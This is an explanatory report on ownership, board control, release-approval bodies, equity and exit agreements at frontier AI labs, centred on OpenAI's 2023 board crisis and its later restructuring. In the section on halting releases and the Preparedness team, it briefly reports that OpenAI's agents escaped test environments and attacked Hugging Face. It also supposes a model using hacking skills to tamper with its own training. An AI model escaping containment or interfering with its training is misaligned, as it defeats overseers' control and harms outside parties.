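# Working conditions, governance and staff independence at frontier AI labs

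## How AI labs are owned, run and staffed

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the current limit of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta are the best-known examples in the United States and Britain, and DeepSeek is the best-known Chinese one. Some employ thousands of people. Anthropic had about 5,300 staff at the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the commentator thezvi. Most employees build models, sell them or run the business. A smaller number, the safety staff, test models for dangerous abilities and work on keeping them under human control.

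In an ordinary American company, the shareholders elect a board of directors, the board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive hires and manages everyone else. An employee who thinks a new model is too dangerous to release therefore works for someone who answers to the board, and the board answers to whoever can replace its members. AI labs differ a good deal in who has that power.

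### Four forms of ownership

OpenAI is a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic both operate under Delaware law, which lets only shareholders with a sizeable stake sue to enforce that balance, so employees and members of the public cannot sue unless they hold such a stake.

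The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls the operating company, OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can replace any of them at any time. It held only 26 percent of the equity when the structure took effect in October 2025, compared with roughly 27 percent for Microsoft and 47 percent for employees, former employees and other investors. The Group's board chooses the chief executive. The Foundation has no shareholders, and its directors choose their own successors.

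Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board, which weakens the Foundation's control over the Group. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who campaigned against the restructuring, argued in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* that the power to hire and fire directors loses much of its force when the two boards have almost the same members. At the time, only one director served solely on the Foundation's board. The Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), who has no vote on the Group's board.

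Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, elects part of its board. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies file before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter piece that lists a bot as co-author and follows the final prospectus, reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors, one of whom needs a further approval, and that the general shareholder vote elects the other three. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1 percent of that general vote, so they decide those three seats. The trustees appoint their own successors. They cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves and would have to install directors willing to do it,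 as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out.

Google DeepMind is a wholly owned subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's publicly listed parent company, which can appoint or remove the lab's directors and chief executive. The head of Google DeepMind reports to the chief executive of Google, who also runs Alphabet and answers to Alphabet's board. Shareholders elect that board, but Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of the votes together through shares that carry ten votes each. Alphabet is not a public benefit corporation, and no nonprofit or trust has a say in who runs the lab.

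xAI is the example of a lab under its founder's control. It has belonged since 2 February 2026 to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, so on paper it is a subsidiary as well, but one man's votes decide everything above it. Under SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class B shares carry ten votes each and their holders alone elect a majority of the board. Musk held 93.6 percent of the Class B shares and 85.1 percent of all votes according to investingLive (2026), which took the figures from the company's May filing. A letter from public fund overseers, which Fortune (2026) reported, put his control at 79 percent, on 42 percent of the equity. The difference matters little, because only a vote of the Class B holders can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. He would have to vote against himself.

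That goes further than founder control usually does. The Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* explains that in most companies with two classes of shares, the board keeps at least the formal authority to dismiss a chief executive, even if the founder could then block or replace the board. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of large shareholders such as pension funds, also objected that the arrangement has no end date. CII (2026) wants extra voting rights to lapse within seven years of a listing unless each class of shareholders votes to extend them.

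Founders hold most of the ordinary shareholder vote at Anthropic, Alphabet and SpaceX. At Anthropic that vote fills three of the seven board seats, while at SpaceX Musk's shares let him fill every seat and protect his own job. This difference is easy to miss in the stock exchange paperwork because both companies count as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, a status that exempts a company from some requirements on independent directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that the trust is the controlling party at Anthropic.

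### The reporting line for safety work

Ownership determines who makes the final decision. The reporting line, the chain of managers and committees through which a concern or decision passes, determines what reaches that person. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical case that helps trace this chain. A routine internal test shows that a new model, with a little manipulation, can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Rivals have just released strong models, and the company wants to respond.

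The researcher who ran the test reports the result to her manager, who takes it to the head of research. The head of research can order a second test, narrow the claim or pass it on, and he usually also has to deliver the model on time. An internal safety group then compares the result with the company's written risk thresholds and recommends a release, a release with stronger safeguards, or a delay. The chief executive decides, and a committee of the board may review that decision before or after it takes effect. Under OpenAI's published safety framework of April 2025, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision.

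By the time the finding reaches the top, it may be one paragraph in a launch document that several people with an interest in the launch have edited. Bullock and Arnold's company then adds safeguards that its own employees consider easy to get around, and misdescribes the test results in public. The researcher at the bottom of the chain may never learn what the board heard.

Management can also change whom researchers report to. In January 2026 OpenAI rehired three researchers from Thinking Machines Lab, a startup, and placed them under its head of applications instead of its head of research. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) describes this as a possible sign that the three wanted to work on products. That would be reasonable, but a company could move a safety team in the same way, and the team's findings would then go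 first to the people responsible for shipping products.

Company announcements tend to use the word "oversight" both for advising against a release and for having the power to stop one. The decision-maker may overrule an adviser, but a release cannot go ahead without the consent of someone who has the power to stop it. Researchers, heads of research and internal safety groups normally advise, while the chief executive can stop a release. Whether anyone can stop one against the chief executive's wishes depends on the board and on what its committees are allowed to do.

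OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation's board, has written authority to stop model releases. In a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security, through a contract between the Foundation and the Group. The committee may require changes to a model or halt its release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, a condition that also appears in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The committee's chair may not be a director of the Group but can attend all meetings of the Group's board and receives the same information as its directors. On safety and security questions, the Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, whereas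 Anthropic's directors have the usual duty to balance the two.

The committee has real power on paper, but it can only act on dangers it hears about, so it depends on people lower down to report them. Its members also owe their seats to a Foundation board that mostly overlaps with the board of the company whose product they would be holding back. Anthropic has a board committee for safety and risk too. In October 2026, The Standard listed its members as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Whether such a committee can block a launch depends on the powers the company's charter, bylaws or contracts give it, not on its title.

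### Employment terms and equity

Most staff of American labs work under at-will employment, the usual US rule that either side may end the job at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. The employer need not prove misconduct. Barret Zoph, one of the three researchers who went back to OpenAI, left Thinking Machines amid the kind of dispute that this rule leaves unresolved. The technology publication Core Memory reported that Mira Murati, who runs the startup, had told staff that it dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct". OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, wrote in a memo that Zoph had told Murati on a Monday that he was considering leaving, that she fired him that Wednesday, and that OpenAI did not share the concerns. Kahn and Goldman, who relate both accounts, could get no comment on the record from Zoph or either company, and neither account is established.

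Pay at these companies comes partly as salary and partly as equity (shares or units that turn into shares). Equity normally vests, which means the employee earns it in instalments, commonly over four years, and loses whatever has not vested on leaving. Vesting schedules vary with the competition for staff. According to Kahn and Goldman, Google and Meta have offered AI researchers large packages that vest early, sometimes letting them turn stock into cash within months.

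Staff who own vested shares cannot always sell them. Shares in a listed company have a market price and a buyer every trading day, although staff usually have to wait some months after a new listing and may trade only in set periods. Anthropic listed recently, at an offer price of $83, and its shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November 2026. OpenAI is still private. It submitted a confidential draft of its listing documents in June, as Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. In November its president talked about going public at the right time, and Ryan, in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*, gives 2027 as the likely year. Staff of a private lab depend on tender offers, which are organised sales where they can sell shares for cash. The company largely decides when a tender offer takes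 place, who may take part and how much each person may sell.

In a hypothetical example, a researcher joins a private lab in California on a salary of $350,000, with equity worth $4 million that vests evenly over four years. Two years later, half the equity has vested and the share price has doubled. She has sold $800,000 of shares in one tender offer, which left her about $500,000 after tax, and she has another $300,000 in savings.

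| What she has | Value | If she resigns today |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and savings | $0.8 million | She keeps it |
| Vested shares, unsold | $3.2 million | She keeps them, but cannot sell until the company allows it |
| Unvested shares | $4.0 million | She loses them |

Of her $4 million in vested wealth, 80 percent is in her employer's shares. If she includes her unvested shares, as most people in her place do when they think about a house or a family, the figure is 90 percent of $8 million. Resigning would cost her more than eleven years' salary. A scandal that halved the share price would cost her $1.6 million in vested shares alone, which gives her a financial reason not to make one public. The totals would be lower if they accounted for tax on her unsold shares. They are also modest for the industry. Kahn and Goldman mention cash pay in the high six and seven figures at the established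 labs, and reported offers from Meta of hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

Non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements limit what employees may say. A non-disclosure agreement is a promise to keep specified information secret, and every technology company has good reason to ask for one. A non-disparagement agreement protects the company's reputation. Employees who sign one promise not to criticise the company, even with statements that are true or already public. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign very broad versions of both agreements or lose their vested equity. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce them. The invented researcher would have risked losing $3.2 million of earned pay if she had refused to sign. Bullock and Arnold add that a court might well refuse to enforce such an agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but that the threat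 of a lawsuit can be enough to keep a person quiet.

A non-compete clause bars employees from working for a rival for a set period after they leave. Californian law makes these clauses void in nearly all employment contracts, which helps explain how researchers in San Francisco can change labs within a week. English courts will enforce a clause that is reasonable in length and scope, so a lab's employees in London may be less free to join a rival than colleagues doing the same work in California.

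### Freedom to speak, to refuse and to leave

These terms bear on three separate freedoms, and an employee can have one of them without the others.

How free employees are to raise a concern depends heavily on whether they take it to a manager, the board, a regulator or the public. The law protects some reports of wrongdoing or danger, known as protected disclosures, by forbidding retaliation, which includes dismissal, demotion and subtler punishments. California's statute is the most important for lab employees. When Bullock and Arnold wrote in mid-2025, it covered only reports of broken laws, but the state has since extended protection to some reports of catastrophic risk from frontier models. Talking to a journalist remains far riskier than talking to an official, and even the federal bill that Bullock and Arnold favour would not protect employees who tell the media about a danger.

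The freedom to refuse means being able to decline a task, such as working on a weapons contract or signing a test report, without punishment. Of the three freedoms, it has the weakest legal protection. Courts in many American states protect employees who refuse to commit a crime, but much of what troubles safety staff is legal. Employees have a right to refuse lawful work only where a contract or company policy grants one. Without that right, an at-will employee who declines such work depends on her manager's goodwill or on being hard to replace.

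At-will employees are free to quit, but those who do lose their unvested equity and, in some places, go months without work in the field. A competitor may compensate a sought-after researcher for these losses. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that people were leaving Thinking Machines because of "insane packages" from OpenAI. No competitor makes such an offer to someone who wants to quit the industry and talk about what she saw there, so she bears the $4 million loss herself.

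## OpenAI's board, from the 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman to the present structure

OpenAI's board was able to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023 because no shareholder had a say in who sat on it. The directors of the nonprofit parent, OpenAI, Inc., chose their own successors and controlled the for-profit subsidiary that built and sold the models. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in that subsidiary by 2024 without getting a seat on the nonprofit's board, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*. Employees held units entitling them to a share of future profits but also had no vote.

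The board had six members at the time. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were co-founders who worked at the company, Brockman as president and Sutskever as chief scientist. The other three came from outside: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of a security research centre at Georgetown University. These independent directors held no equity, as OpenAI (2023) stated when it announced the dismissal, so they had no money to lose by putting the nonprofit's mission first. Sutskever gave them the fourth vote they needed for a majority.

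### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November the four directors removed Altman as chief executive and as a director, and took the chairmanship from Brockman. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board in doing its job, but they gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board had announced that Brockman would stay on under her, but he quit the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023), citing The Information, reports that three more people followed him, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki.

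On Saturday the chief operating officer told staff in a memo that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's safety, security or finances, and called it a breakdown in communication. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and he came to the office on Sunday to negotiate. The talks failed, and the board replaced Murati, who wanted him back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Late that night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

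The staff letter began to circulate within hours. The signers threatened to join Altman at Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and Brockman and then resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. About 500 of some 770 employees had signed by Monday morning, and more than 700 by the end of the day. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. In the end, 95 percent of employees signed, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

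Late on Tuesday the two sides reached an agreement in principle. Altman and Brockman returned to the company without board seats. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, also joined the board. Altman accepted an outside investigation.

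Although no court or investor had overruled them, the directors gave up a power they still held in law, because using it would probably have left them in charge of a company with almost no staff.

### Why nearly everyone signed

People have explained the letter by loyalty, money, peer pressure and the board's silence. Fortune (2024) favoured loyalty and described a workforce united around a common mission. Brockman's and Pachocki's resignations fit that explanation, since both quit before Microsoft had offered anybody a job. But Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues, in *Before OpenAI Ousted Altman, Employees Disagreed Over AI 'Safety'*, reported arguments among employees before the dismissal.

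The argument that employees supported Altman for money rests on a tender offer. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' units at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and if most of the researchers had followed him out, the units would have lost most of their value.

Microsoft's offer also made signing less financially risky, because its chief technology officer publicly promised to match OpenAI employees' pay. Someone who signed would save the tender offer if the threat worked, and would have a job at the same pay if it failed. Signing was therefore in most employees' financial interest, but this does not establish that they signed for that reason, since loyal employees had the same incentives as greedy ones. Comparing the signatures with the size of each person's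 holding might separate the two motives, but OpenAI has not published the figures.

Employees told Business Insider in December 2023 that colleagues had pressured them to sign the letter and that few of them had wanted to work for Microsoft. The number of signatures rose from 500 to 700 in one day, which may have been because holdouts were pressured or because many people were asleep when the letter first went round.

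Transformer named four people, all known for their concern about AI safety, who apparently did not sign the letter: Leopold Aschenbrenner, Cullen O'Keefe, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike. Leike did call on the board to resign. All four had left OpenAI by the following May. Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed, later said the company had questioned him about his loyalty and his actions during the crisis. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi found his account credible. OpenAI has denied that the concerns he raised led to his dismissal. Even if his account is right, it describes events months after the letter, so it is weak evidence about why others signed.

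The signers complained that the directors had never supplied written evidence for their allegations, despite many requests. But two of the signers, Sutskever and Murati, knew the allegations very well. Sutskever had compiled a dossier on Altman for the independent directors, and he testified in October 2025, in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that most of the screenshots in it came from Murati. In his public apology, Sutskever said that he had never meant to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite it. More information would not have changed the decision to sign for these two, at least, but it might have for some of the other 700, who had only the board's one vague sentence to go on.

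Toner gave her own explanation in May 2024 on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said staff had come to believe that either Altman would return with a new board or the company would be destroyed. She also mentioned the tender offer and people's fear of opposing Altman. Taylor replied for OpenAI that more than 95 percent of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement, and that the outside investigation had found no concern about product safety behind the dismissal. Toner has an obvious interest, but her account fits the evidence better than any single motive does. Employees who admired Altman, wanted to sell their units or cared about the mission all had a reason to prevent a collapse, and Microsoft's offer made a collapse look likely.

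### The law firm's review

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people, examined more than 30,000 documents and finished in March 2024. OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report. The firm concluded that Altman's "conduct did not mandate removal", and he returned to the board.

WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct did not require the previous board to dismiss him, but that the board had acted within its broad discretion in doing so. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. It criticised the directors for acting hastily, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond.

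Employees had no way to share information with the investigators confidentially, according to a Washington Post report cited by Transformer. This is a serious weakness in an inquiry about candour. The directors' grievances included an allegation that Altman had misled one board member about whether McCauley wanted Toner off the board, and Sutskever was said to have listed some 20 occasions on which Altman misled executives. Much of the evidence for this would have to come from people who worked with Altman. An employee who wanted to contradict him had to do so under her own name, when he was again running the company and nearly all her colleagues had signed a letter calling for his return. If few employees came forward, we can therefore infer little about what they knew.

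After the review, Toner and McCauley said in a statement that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". The governance reforms OpenAI promised included an anonymous whistleblower hotline, which came too late to be used during the investigation.

### The 2025 restructuring

The crisis left the nonprofit in control, but OpenAI's investors wanted a more conventional company. According to Business Standard, the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in late 2024 would become debt unless it converted to a business in which investors could own shares with no cap on profits. That December, the company proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would keep a large stake but lose control.

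Some former employees opposed the plan. The Decoder reported that a group who had worked at OpenAI between 2018 and 2024 told the court in Musk's case that nonprofit control had been a critical condition of their joining. Others wrote to the California attorney general, as *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) reported in April 2025. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, mattered more than any individual objector because they supervise charitable assets in those states. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

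The final agreement came in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of OpenAI Group and a right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. It also kept control of the Group's board. The two attorneys general had insisted on the safety committee's power to halt releases and on the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions.

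Delaware also requires OpenAI to notify the state's attorney general before it makes significant changes to its governance. It gave the Foundation, whose board still includes Altman, a year to have at least two directors who do not sit on the Group's board. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the safety committee, was the first. Paul Christiano became the second in September 2026, about a month before the deadline.

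The wording of the mission matters because the mission now limits what directors may consider. A scholar of nonprofit accountability, writing in Business Standard, noticed that OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement, which he regards as a significant shift. The deletion is weaker evidence of a change in priorities than it appears, because the board that dismissed Altman had already left out that word in 2023, when it described the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most work) "benefits all of humanity".

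### Who can halt a release

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

The Safety Advisory Group is a panel of OpenAI leaders from different departments, and the company's leadership may reject its advice. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, Sandhini Agarwal chaired the group in April 2025, and the position rotates every year. OpenAI did not name the other members in the framework. A former employee told Obsolete that even inside the company it was hard to tell what safety promises OpenAI had made, whether it had kept them and who was working on them.

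The Safety and Security Committee can overrule the leadership, but it began with much less independence. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, Altman was one of the four directors leading it, so he would have helped review his own decisions. He left that September, when the committee became an independent body under Kolter (OpenAI, *An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Its other members were then D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive. The 2025 agreements made Kolter's role more important (Fortune, 2025).

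Christiano, who joined the committee, is openly worried about losing control of AI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He added that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

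Outsiders have little evidence for judging the committee. Kolter told the Associated Press in 2025 that the committee could request a delay until the company had put particular safeguards in place, but would not say whether it had ever done so. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, after its AI agents had escaped from test environments that summer. Kolter had not commented publicly on those incidents, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. The committee presumably accepted Astra's release, but the public does not know on what conditions.

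The Mission Advisory Council is the most obscure of the three bodies. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to all three bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressing the council as a body responsible for overseeing safety. The 2025 framework gives the council no part in release decisions and does not name its members, so employees should not assume it can block a release.

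| Body | Known members | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI leaders; Agarwal chaired it in April 2025 | Recommends safeguards |
| Company leadership | Altman and those he designates | Approves or rejects the recommendations |
| Safety and Security Committee | Kolter (chair) and Christiano, with other Foundation directors | Can require changes or halt a release |
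| Mission Advisory Council | Not named in the 2025 framework | None under that framework |

OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The company's new monitoring of its models added about 20 percent to computing costs. OpenAI also has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the legal requirements of California and the European Union, and the two frameworks overlap in places.

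### Changes at the head of the Preparedness team

The Preparedness team does much of the testing that the committees rely on. OpenAI set it up in late 2023 to measure and reduce catastrophic risks from its models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In July 2024, OpenAI moved the team's first head, MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, to research on AI reasoning without a public announcement. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power.

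His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in the spring of 2025 and became, in his own words, an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI said at the time that it had spread preparedness work across several teams and brought safety governance together under the Safety Advisory Group. It advertised for a new head of preparedness in December 2025 and hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026.

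In July 2026, Johannes Heidecke, who led safety, left OpenAI, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis, as Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reported. The safety department moved under Mia Glaese, whose job covers both research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that combining the two would give safety staff a say earlier in model development. He may be right, but safety staff now report to an executive who also has research goals to meet.

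In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson said the team still existed and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

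*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) first repeated the Financial Times report and then added OpenAI's denial. In both accounts, the work was divided among senior staff in existing teams, and nobody appears to have lost a job over it. The accounts differ on whether these people still form a team. For an employee with a worrying test result, it matters more that Jain is now the lowest manager in the chain who sees all the risks together. If the finding falls between two subjects, such as a model that uses hacking skills to interfere with its own training, the employee would depend on her to notice the connection.

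### What Musk's lawsuit revealed

Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed its purpose by turning it into a moneymaking business. The case produced sworn evidence about the 2023 board that WilmerHale's summary had left out.

In his deposition, Sutskever said that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman. He sent his 52-page dossier to the independent directors as a disappearing email because he feared that Altman would find a way to suppress it. He admitted that he had believed some of Murati's claims without checking them with the people concerned, and called the board's process rushed. He had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way about the dismissal. By his account, the directors discussed a merger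 with Anthropic that weekend, which he opposed.

This testimony supports both sides of the argument over the dismissal. The board had much more material than its one-sentence explanation suggested, but it had tested that material poorly and had no plan for the staff's reaction.

The court also unsealed Brockman's private notes from 2017, in which he wrote that the founders could not honestly say they were committed to the nonprofit if they might switch to a for-profit structure three months later. OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had quoted the notes out of context.

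The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. The nine jurors took about two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it on 18 May and dismissed his claims. She said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

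The jury ruled only on the three-year time limit, not on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict therefore leaves open whether the conversion was lawful or a breach of trust. Musk promised to appeal, and Bloomberg Law described his core claims as untested. For now, the two attorneys general are the outsiders best placed to enforce the nonprofit's control.

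### Can a board act against staff who own equity?

Many people concluded from Altman's dismissal in 2023 that a board cannot use its power against a workforce that holds equity. Dismissing a chief executive achieves little unless enough people stay to run the company. Employees can leave together, and their equity gives them a reason to side with whoever will protect its value. *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (ETV Bharat, August 2026) reported that OpenAI had recently bought back nearly $7 billion of shares at a valuation of $852 billion, ten times the price of the 2023 tender offer.

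The directors may have lost the dispute because they handled the dismissal badly. They gave no example of what Altman had done, warned nobody and went through two interim chief executives in three days. They might have kept more of the staff's support if they had prepared their case and found a lasting successor, but Murati knew much of the case against Altman and still sided with him.

The threat to leave also depended on Microsoft, which had the money and a reason to hire all 770 people at once. Hiring OpenAI's present workforce would be much harder for any employer, because it is several times larger and holds far more valuable equity. But if a few dozen leading researchers left for a rival, that might be enough to make a board back down.

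Employees do not always put the value of their equity first. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition in 2026 for slower frontier development, which could well reduce the value of their shares. This is only partial evidence that they would support a board that slowed the company down, because signing a petition is easier than accepting an actual loss.

The 2023 case supports only the conclusion that the directors could not dismiss a popular chief executive without explaining why, at a time when another company had offered every employee a job and a large share sale depended on his return. The Safety and Security Committee can delay a model for a few weeks without removing anyone, and most employees would lose little by waiting. A long delay that Altman refused to accept would be harder to enforce. The Foundation's directors could do so only by acting against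 managers whom most of them also oversee as directors of the Group, and the staff would again have to choose a side.

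## Resignations from OpenAI and the exit agreements that bound leavers

OpenAI's safety staff could also object by leaving, and many had left within a year of Altman's return. At first, few explained why in public, probably in part because of the exit agreement that came to light in May 2024.

### The Superalignment team

OpenAI created the Superalignment team in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They had four years to find a way to control superintelligence, a hypothetical AI much more capable than any person. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute is processing power. Leike wrote on Twitter that 20 percent was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating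 ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

The promise could have meant very different amounts of compute. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source who said nobody told the team how to calculate it. It might have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the rest in the fourth. OpenAI had also promised the compute to the problem of superalignment and expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted compute used outside the Superalignment team.

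Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that the team never got anything close to 20 percent. It drew on the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reset every quarter, and they routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budget rounds. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati took part in the decisions. The team published a paper that December on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

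Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker in April 2026 that the team received 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute, often on its oldest hardware, according to the summary in *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*. Even at 5 percent a year, the team should have received more than that unless OpenAI's total compute had grown to at least two and a half times its July 2023 level. The figures clearly fit only the reading that put most of the compute in the fourth year, and OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months.

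The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five told Kahn it got worse after the November 2023 crisis. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start, which would mean the refusals were not simply a punishment for Sutskever's vote against Altman. Sutskever never came back to work after Altman's return, so the team had lost the one person with enough standing to argue for its share.

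Sutskever announced in mid-May 2024 that he was leaving and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that was safe and beneficial. Leike's first message was just "I resigned". On 17 May he explained that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities and had reached a breaking point (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which put part of the anonymous sources' account on the record.

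OpenAI told the remaining members of the Superalignment team, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work. Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and described an approach to safety with more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on controlling future ones. Many researchers would defend that approach, but it puts less effort into the problem that OpenAI had given the team four years to solve.

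### Who else left, and their reasons

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, quit in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. That August he told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the number of people working on AGI safety had fallen within months from about 30 to about 16. Goldman named ten who had left, including Leike and two co-founders, Sutskever and John Schulman.

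The count is Kokotajlo's own estimate. He had left four months earlier, although he still had friends doing this work at the company, and the total depends on whom he counted as AGI safety staff. It does not show how many people OpenAI hired for similar work or how fast staff were leaving other departments. In its reply to Goldman, OpenAI defended its safety record but gave no number. Ten of the names are public, so the number of departures is probably about right, but the reasons are less certain. Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up", but admitted that he could not speak for all of them. Leike and Schulman stayed in the field by moving to Anthropic.

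Suchir Balaji, a researcher who left that August after nearly four years, objected instead that OpenAI broke copyright law by training models on material from the web, and that chatbots did society more harm than good. OpenAI replied that its use of public data was fair use.

Miles Brundage, who led a team on readiness for AGI, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years. He wanted to work with fewer constraints, and wrote that OpenAI had placed growing limits on what he could publish. He also thought outsiders would take his warnings more seriously if they did not come from industry. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, speculated that Brundage also minded losing parts of his job to newly hired executives, though he did not give that as a reason.

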